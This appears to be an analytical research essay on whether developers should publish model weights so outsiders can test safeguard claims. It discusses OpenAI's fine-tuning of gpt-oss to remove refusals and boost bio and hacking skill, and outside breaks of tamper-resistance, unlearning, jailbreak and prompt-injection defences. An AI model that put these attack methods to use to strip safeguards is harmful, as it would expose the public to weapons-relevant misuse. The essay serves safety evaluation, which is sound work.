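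The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at a task. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including the WMDP questions and laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors for it to find. For computer security, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

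The released model scored about zero on a private set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The attacked model scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%, but it fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Across four biology tests, it beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. The hacking training brought little improvement, and the model could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without help.

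OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal safety group concluded that the attacked version of gpt-oss was below that level too, and the company released the original. OpenAI's case for release therefore depends on the model being tolerably safe even after its safeguards fail.

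### What outsiders can check in gpt-oss

Anyone with suitable hardware can measure how easily gpt-oss's refusals can be removed. Anyone with enough money can also try to train it beyond the level that Wallace and colleagues reached, and one clear success would show that they had underestimated the worst case. A critic might find the claim about the High level harder to refute, because OpenAI weighs test results together with threat models and safeguards rather than setting a single failure threshold.

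Repeating the original experiment is also difficult. OpenAI withheld the attacked models, its internal training program and some of the training data, and some of the tests are private. Wallace and colleagues say the version they attacked had similar capabilities to the released one, but outsiders can't compare the two.

The claims about filtering are harder still to check. OpenAI says only that it reused GPT-4o's filters to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. Wallace and colleagues add that the company roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the training data. They had no matched baseline to measure the effect, so they used o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction. After they removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology, which suggests that halving the data made little difference. But the models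 may differ in many other ways, and o4-mini's weights are private.

Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker might gain little from quickly training gpt-oss on more biology text. Elsewhere they acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might improve the model further. Outsiders can test this with the released weights and a large collection of biology papers, but they can't measure what the original filter achieved.

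### How much a four-month lead matters

A model does less additional harm if attackers can already get an equally capable one. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that this had been the average gap since January. They used an index that combines many tests of general ability. A rough estimate of the extra harm from a release is

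*E* = *p* × *d* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that attackers remove the safeguard, *d* is the extra harm per month compared with using the best existing open model, and *L* is the number of months until another open model catches up. Reducing *p* from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers *E* by only 11%, while reducing *L* from eight months to four halves it. For a safeguard that will probably fail, the model's lead matters more than a modest improvement in the safeguard.

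The value of *L* is uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. However, some private tests may exaggerate the gap by running open models through services that degrade them. The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly on which open models trailed by about seven months, but neither this figure nor the eight-month one measures the lead in dangerous biology.

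gpt-oss-120b probably had no lead in general ability over other open models. Epoch AI rates it at 140.8, compared with 145.8 for an open Qwen3 model released eleven days earlier, although the margins of error overlap. The results for biology are less clear. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests, but gpt-oss was significantly better than other open models at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, even before they fine-tuned it for harm. They did not fine-tune the other models this way, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds.

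They also warn that each release in a series could look harmless compared with the last, while together the releases bring open models to a dangerous level. A developer who measures only the lead over existing models would miss this. A release with a four-month lead also gives every attacker four months with a capability that no other open model has, which may be too long if the possible harm is a pandemic. The hazard argument is therefore a good reason to withhold the weights of a leading model for some time, but a poor reason to withhold those of a model that is already behind the open ones.

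Anthropic's experimental models look like the second kind. Even the unfiltered model scored only 33.7% on WMDP, while Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, scored 65% on the harder biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues selected. The tests are not identical, but the gap is large enough that an attacker would have had little reason to want either of Anthropic's models.

### The untreated model and the removed documents

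For a leading model, the matched baseline could be the most dangerous file to release, because it has no safeguard to break. This is a good reason to withhold the baseline, but not the treated model. Even without the baseline, critics can retrain the treated model on unrelated text to look for suppressed knowledge. If they need the baseline too, the developer could run their retraining experiments on it and return only the scores.

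The removed documents can also be hazardous, so O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs. But a developer can describe what it removed without releasing the documents, and in 2025 the same researchers complained that no leading developer had given a precise description.

Anthropic's later documents suggest little change. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card describes a new model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". It uses the same words about Claude Opus 4.7 on its Transparency Hub. Readers can't tell from this description whether the company filtered out any weapons information, or how much.

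*Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the model's July card, says the model is weaker at computer attacks and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. This could mean that Anthropic filtered documents or that it left out practice tasks later in training. An attacker might have to teach a filtered model the facts, whereas a model that only missed the practice tasks may already know them.

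The best defence of this silence is not strong. A detailed account would show attackers which texts to supply, but they could find many of the gaps by questioning the model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues also published their classifiers' scores, the chosen threshold and the effect on WMDP without exposing any dangerous documents. Anthropic could report at least that much about the models it sells, along with how many documents it removed.

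Developers have a better case for withholding the classifier itself, because an attacker could run it on a public web collection to find the documents it was built to exclude.

### The safeguard is one layer of a hosted system

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend important software, while Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and computer security. If Anthropic released Fable 5's weights for outside safety testing, it would also be releasing Mythos 5, and the tests would not cover the safeguards that distinguish the two.

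People who favour open release accept part of this argument. In EleutherAI's blog post on Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues say that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users must go through an interface that the developer monitors. *TamperBench* distinguishes defences built into the weights from those that a company applies during or after a customer's fine-tuning. The second kind works only if a company controls the process, so it can't be evaluated by testing downloaded weights. A hosting company can also repair its filters after someone breaks them.

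This reason for withholding the weights applies to claims about the hosted service, but some companies also claim that they filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data. That claim is about the weights, and the filters on the hosted service make it harder to check. Those filters would also be useless if someone stole the weights, so a developer who cites data filtering as protection in case of theft needs a test of the weights to support it.

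### Commercial value and embarrassment

A company spends heavily on training and recovers the money by charging for access. A competitor with the weights could offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it. Anthropic also tries to stop rivals from learning from its models through the hosted service. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, as quoted on the forum Hacker News, says that using Claude to develop competing models violates Anthropic's terms. It adds that the company now limits Claude's help with building frontier language models, to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms.

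Protecting an expensive product is a legitimate reason to withhold its weights, but it has nothing to do with whether the safeguard works. This reason is also far weaker for small or older models. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its hosted model GPT-5, which Epoch AI rates about nine points higher, so outsiders had a model to test without OpenAI releasing the weights of its best product.

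A company is less likely to admit that it fears embarrassment. The strongest argument for this fear is that public tests penalise the companies that allow them. If critics break a released research model, headlines may call the company's products unsafe, while a rival that released nothing escapes criticism. Lawyers might also worry about harm done with a modified copy. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that disclaims liability for damage, but those terms may not stop a victim who never accepted them from suing.

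Developers who release weights can be unfairly embarrassed when outsiders break a safeguard, but making a narrow claim reduces this unfairness. A developer who labels the model as experimental and states how large an attack the safeguard is meant to withstand has less to explain when a larger attack succeeds. TAR's developers narrowed their claim after outsiders broke the safeguard, which left readers better informed. Readers should trust a safeguard less if they learn that the company withheld the weights because it expected an embarrassing break.

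### Substitutes for open release

A developer with a good reason to keep a model can still let outsiders test part of the claim.

| Substitute | What outsiders can test | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Small model treated in the same way | The method, including under retraining, and its effect if there is a baseline | That it works at full size |
| Delayed release | The exact model, by any method | The claim while the model is new |
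| Supervised access for chosen testers | The current model, as far as the terms allow | The choice of testers and the completeness of their report |
| Code alone | Whether the method works for others | That the developer's own model works |

A small model is usually the best choice for a claim about a method, even though its resistance may not carry over to a larger model. Anthropic has already trained suitable pairs of models. Releasing a pair would reveal information about the company's architecture and training that it may consider valuable. To avoid this, it could train another pair with a public architecture and public data.

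Delaying the release of weights makes sense when the hazard shrinks as other models catch up. In April 2026 an open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI had launched eight months earlier. If OpenAI had promised to publish GPT-5's weights after a year, attackers would already have had an open model of similar general ability by then. Such a promise is more useful if the developer makes it at launch and publishes a hash of the weights file with it. The developer should also say in advance what would justify a longer delay, such as a continuing lead in dangerous biology, because otherwise it could cancel the release after finding a flaw.

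A delayed test comes too late to protect the first users, but it shows whether the developer's past claims were reliable. Readers can consider that record when judging the developer's next claim.

Supervised access lets testers examine a current model, but much depends on what they may do and publish. OpenAI asked METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method for the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. It gave them a draft of the paper, private details of the data and methods, and an hour to question the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent, and published its reasons for rejecting the other three.

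In response to the review, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in protocols and a new test whose answers were not online. It refused to drop an older protocol test that the reviewers considered an imperfect measure of real risk, because it thought removing the test would leave a large gap. Readers can judge that disagreement for themselves. They have less information for judging Anthropic's report, in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that METR's outside testing was consistent with the company's own assessment. A contract that gives testers the weights, allows retraining and guarantees their right to publish would answer most objections to supervised access.

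Releasing only the code is the weakest substitute for releasing the weights when a claim is about a particular model, especially one trained on filtered data, because critics have to train their own copy to test the claim.

### Telling a sound reason from a convenient one

Even an excellent reason for keeping the weights is no evidence that the safeguard works. These questions help to decide whether the developer could have offered more:

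- Does the reason apply to a small, weak model treated in the same way? If it doesn't, the developer should explain why it hasn't released one.
- With its safeguards removed, would the model be better at the dangerous task than existing open models? A developer who says so should have measured it, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.
- When will the reason stop applying? A hazard that depends on a lead over open models should come with a date or a condition for release.
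- Does the reason cover everything the developer has withheld? Dangerous documents don't explain silence about how many the filter removed.
- Is the claim about the service or about the weights? Hosted filters justify withholding only for claims about the service.
- Did the developer give the reason before it knew how the safeguard performed? A reason that first appears after a bad internal result deserves suspicion.
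- Can anyone outside the company test the model and publish an unfavourable result without permission?

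## Whether release has made claims more reliable

The reliability of published safety claims has two parts. The survival rate is the share of tested claims that still hold after outsiders test them. The correction time is how long a false claim stands before someone publicly refutes it and the developer changes it. Publishing weights could improve one without the other. It might raise the survival rate if developers who expect attacks test more carefully before making claims, and it might shorten the correction time because outsiders can start testing on the day of the release.

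Both figures leave out the claims that nobody tests. If outsiders test 20 claims out of 100 and five survive, the survival rate is 25%, but the rate for the other 80 may be higher or lower, since testers don't choose claims at random.

### The record of defences against adversarial examples

Safeguards for language models are too new to have a long record. Researchers have studied defences against adversarial examples for longer, mostly for programs that label images.

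In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), three researchers tested nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading conference. The papers argued that each defence would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The researchers broke six completely and one partly while keeping to each paper's threat model. They released the attacks and their own rebuilt versions of the defences.

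Two claims survived. One was for adversarial training, which trains a program on attacked images until it labels them correctly. Its developers had already run all the checks the researchers recommend. The other claim was reliable because it was modest. Its developers had attacked their own model properly and reported only 16% accuracy, at an attack strength where adversarial training keeps more than 70%.

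*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences its team chose. The code for every defence was public or available on request, and in at least one case the team attacked models that the developers had trained. The team sent its results to all the developers, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

Developers had become more careful in the meantime. The 2020 team estimates that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had stopped their attacks too soon. One group ran its attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported that its defence kept 50% accuracy. The 2020 team ran a standard attack on it for 400 steps, noticed that the attack succeeded only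 by chance, and changed how it estimated the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence's accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

The team needed no new techniques to find these faults, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried, so the developers could have found the faults themselves. Motive probably explains part of why they didn't, since an outsider whose attack fails suspects a mistake in the attack and keeps working.

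In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models and got past all of them. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. The twelve included circuit breakers and Meta SecAlign, which both have public weights.

Across the three studies, outsiders tested 34 defences, and two survived intact. This is not an estimate of the survival rate for all defences, because the attackers chose which ones to test. The 2020 team considered only papers from three major conferences and kept one defence for each basic idea, but did not drop any after seeing the results. If anything, papers that passed review at those conferences should have been better than average.

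Between 2018 and 2020, the share of tested defences with available code rose from four of nine to thirteen of thirteen, while the number that withstood testing fell from two to none. The samples are too small and too different to be evidence that openness made the defences worse. They also provide no evidence that developers who share their code make sounder claims in the first place.

### Thousands of examples and hundreds of steps

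*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey that first appeared in September 2025, describes a similar gap for tamper resistance. Developers often report that a safeguard resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to the survey, outside tests support resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

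One figure counts training examples and the other counts training steps. The number of examples is the number of steps times the examples per step. At 32 examples per step, which Qi and colleagues used in one of their attacks on TAR, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps. A developer who claims resistance to 10,000 examples and an outsider who finds resistance to 300 steps may therefore be describing roughly the same amount of training. At four examples per step, 10,000 examples would take 2,500 steps, and the outsider would have found much less resistance than the developer claimed.

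*TamperBench* repeats the observation but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. Casper co-authored both papers, so even people who worked on a finding can change its meaning when they summarise it.

The survey's evidence is also weaker than the figures suggest. Casper and colleagues offer the comparison "to the best of our knowledge" and cite 13 papers, but do not list each developer's claims beside the outsiders' findings. Some of the 13 can't show a safeguard's failure point if it is above a few dozen steps. Che and colleagues, for example, stopped their attacks at 16. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a November talk, Casper (2025) put the limit lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". The number is best read as an informed impression.

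Individual cases support the general point better than the survey's figures do. The number of steps TAR was claimed to withstand fell from thousands to hundreds, and both sides counted in steps, so the drop is real. With RepNoise, the length of the attack mattered less than whether the attacker shuffled the training data.

Data filtering may be an exception. Casper said in his talk that choosing the training data carefully improves tamper resistance about tenfold. But he co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, in which the developers ran the 10,000-step attack on their own models. The outside test by Rosati and colleagues lasted 293 steps, and nobody outside the project appears to have published one of the full 10,000.

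### How long the released models lasted

The table lists the main claims about language models that came with public weights. The times are approximate and run from the first announcement to the first published outside attack that contradicted the developers' results or their explanation of them.

| Claim | Announced | What was public | Time to first outside break | Developers' caveat or response |
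|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | October 2023 | Weights | 4 months | Warned at release that some knowledge might remain |
| RMU | March 2024 | Weights, code, data | At most 7 months | Had left retraining out of the claim |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | Weights, code | At most 7 months | Warned at release that high learning rates could defeat it |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | Weights | Under 2 months | Had limited the claim to single-turn conversations |
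| TAR | August 2024 | Weights, code | 4 months | Replaced the checkpoint, then narrowed the claim |
| Meta SecAlign | July 2025 | Weights | 3 months | Acknowledged the weakness and built a successor |
| Deep Ignorance | August 2025 | Weights, code, most of the data | No clear break; first known outside attack after 14 months | Too early to tell |

Outsiders broke six of the seven, in a median of about four months. The breaks varied in seriousness. The TAR break refuted the developers' main claim, while the first circuit breakers break used an attack that no user of a hosted model could run.

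The median also leaves out every false claim that nobody has refuted yet. Suppose there were 20 false claims and outsiders refuted six of them in about four months each. The median would be about four months, but the other 14 claims would still be unrefuted, so the typical correction time for all 20 would be unknown and possibly very long.

Seven cases are too few for firm conclusions, and two selection effects bias the sample in opposite directions. Developers who publish weights are probably more confident in their safety claims than those who don't, and if that confidence is at all justified, their claims should survive testing more often than average. But the claims in the table are well known partly because outsiders broke them, which makes the survival rate look worse.

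There is also no comparison group of claims made without releasing weights. The closest match is Anthropic's filtering study, which appeared in the same month as *Deep Ignorance* but can't be tested by outsiders. But the first known outside attack on the public *Deep Ignorance* models came 14 months after their release, so for more than a year the release made little visible difference.

### What the norm has achieved

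The best evidence for publishing weights is that developers have changed their claims. In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues ended their abstract by stating that their results "demonstrate that tamper-resistance is a tractable problem". In the February 2025 version, they say only that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". The paper's public record gives no reason for the change, but it came two months after the outside test. Meta SecAlign's developers also revised their paper after outsiders broke the models.

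One release can also support many tests. Qi and colleagues, Che and colleagues, and *TamperBench* all tested attacks on TAR models that the developers had published. Each used different attacks and measures, and none needed the developers' help. A reader who doubts one result can compare it with the others.

Outsiders might have found some of these faults even without the weights. Human testers broke the hosted model Cygnet soon after its launch using only a chat window. For claims about prompts, having the weights mainly makes the search for faults easier. Weights matter much more for testing claims about retraining or about what a model has forgotten, so if release shortens the correction time, it should do so mostly for those claims.

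### What it has not changed

Critics of the norm are right that researchers still cite broken methods, but citation counts can't show whether this does harm. Papers from 2026 still include RMU, often as a comparison method known to be weak, which is a good use of it. The harm comes when someone relies on the original claim. Corrections can be easy to miss. For example, the first version of the TAR paper, with its claim about thousands of steps, is still online beside the corrected one.

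Nobody seems to have published a count of how often reviewers ask for weights. But in the 2020 study of image defences, at least two of the thirteen papers had passed review without testing any adaptive attacks. Reviewers who accept that are unlikely to insist on weights, although standards may have risen since.

No one seems to have counted how often safety papers come with weights. Of the ten defences that the *TamperBench* team attacked or rebuilt, at least five had public weights. But the team chose defences it could run, and it says researchers have proposed dozens, so the share for the whole field could be much lower. A proper count would check, for every safety paper from one conference, whether a reader can download the model it describes.

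Most methods also get little outside attention. Casper and colleagues cite 26 papers on ways to make unlearning resist tampering, and note that nobody has yet thoroughly compared all the types of method. They know of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

People often tamper with open models. In his talk, Casper mentioned about 7,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that users had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Those uploads show that ordinary refusal training is easy to undo, but they test a particular developer's claim only if whoever modified the model also reports how much training it took and what the model could do before and after.

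Few people seem to do careful testing. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, is an author of all three studies of defences described above and of the test of TAR and RepNoise. The four papers' findings that defences can be broken are therefore less independent than findings from four unrelated teams would be. If few people do this testing, the number of claims outsiders can check may depend more on how much time those specialists have than on how many developers publish weights.

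Those specialists have reason to choose well-known targets, because breaking one interests more readers. They also look for clear claims. Qi and colleagues explain that they picked RepNoise and TAR because the developers of both had defined a threat model and said when the defence would fail. A developer who states claims clearly is therefore more likely to be publicly refuted than one who publishes something vague, and readers who count refutations without allowing for this will distrust the wrong developers.

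Random selection would remove much of this unfairness. A funder could pick 20 released models at random each year, pay two teams to attack each one, and publish every result, including failed attacks. That would give the first measure of how often safety claims hold up that did not depend on which models attackers chose. To measure the effect of release itself, a conference could choose half of its accepted safety papers at random, ask for their models' weights to be released, and compare how many errors outsiders found in each half over the next two years.
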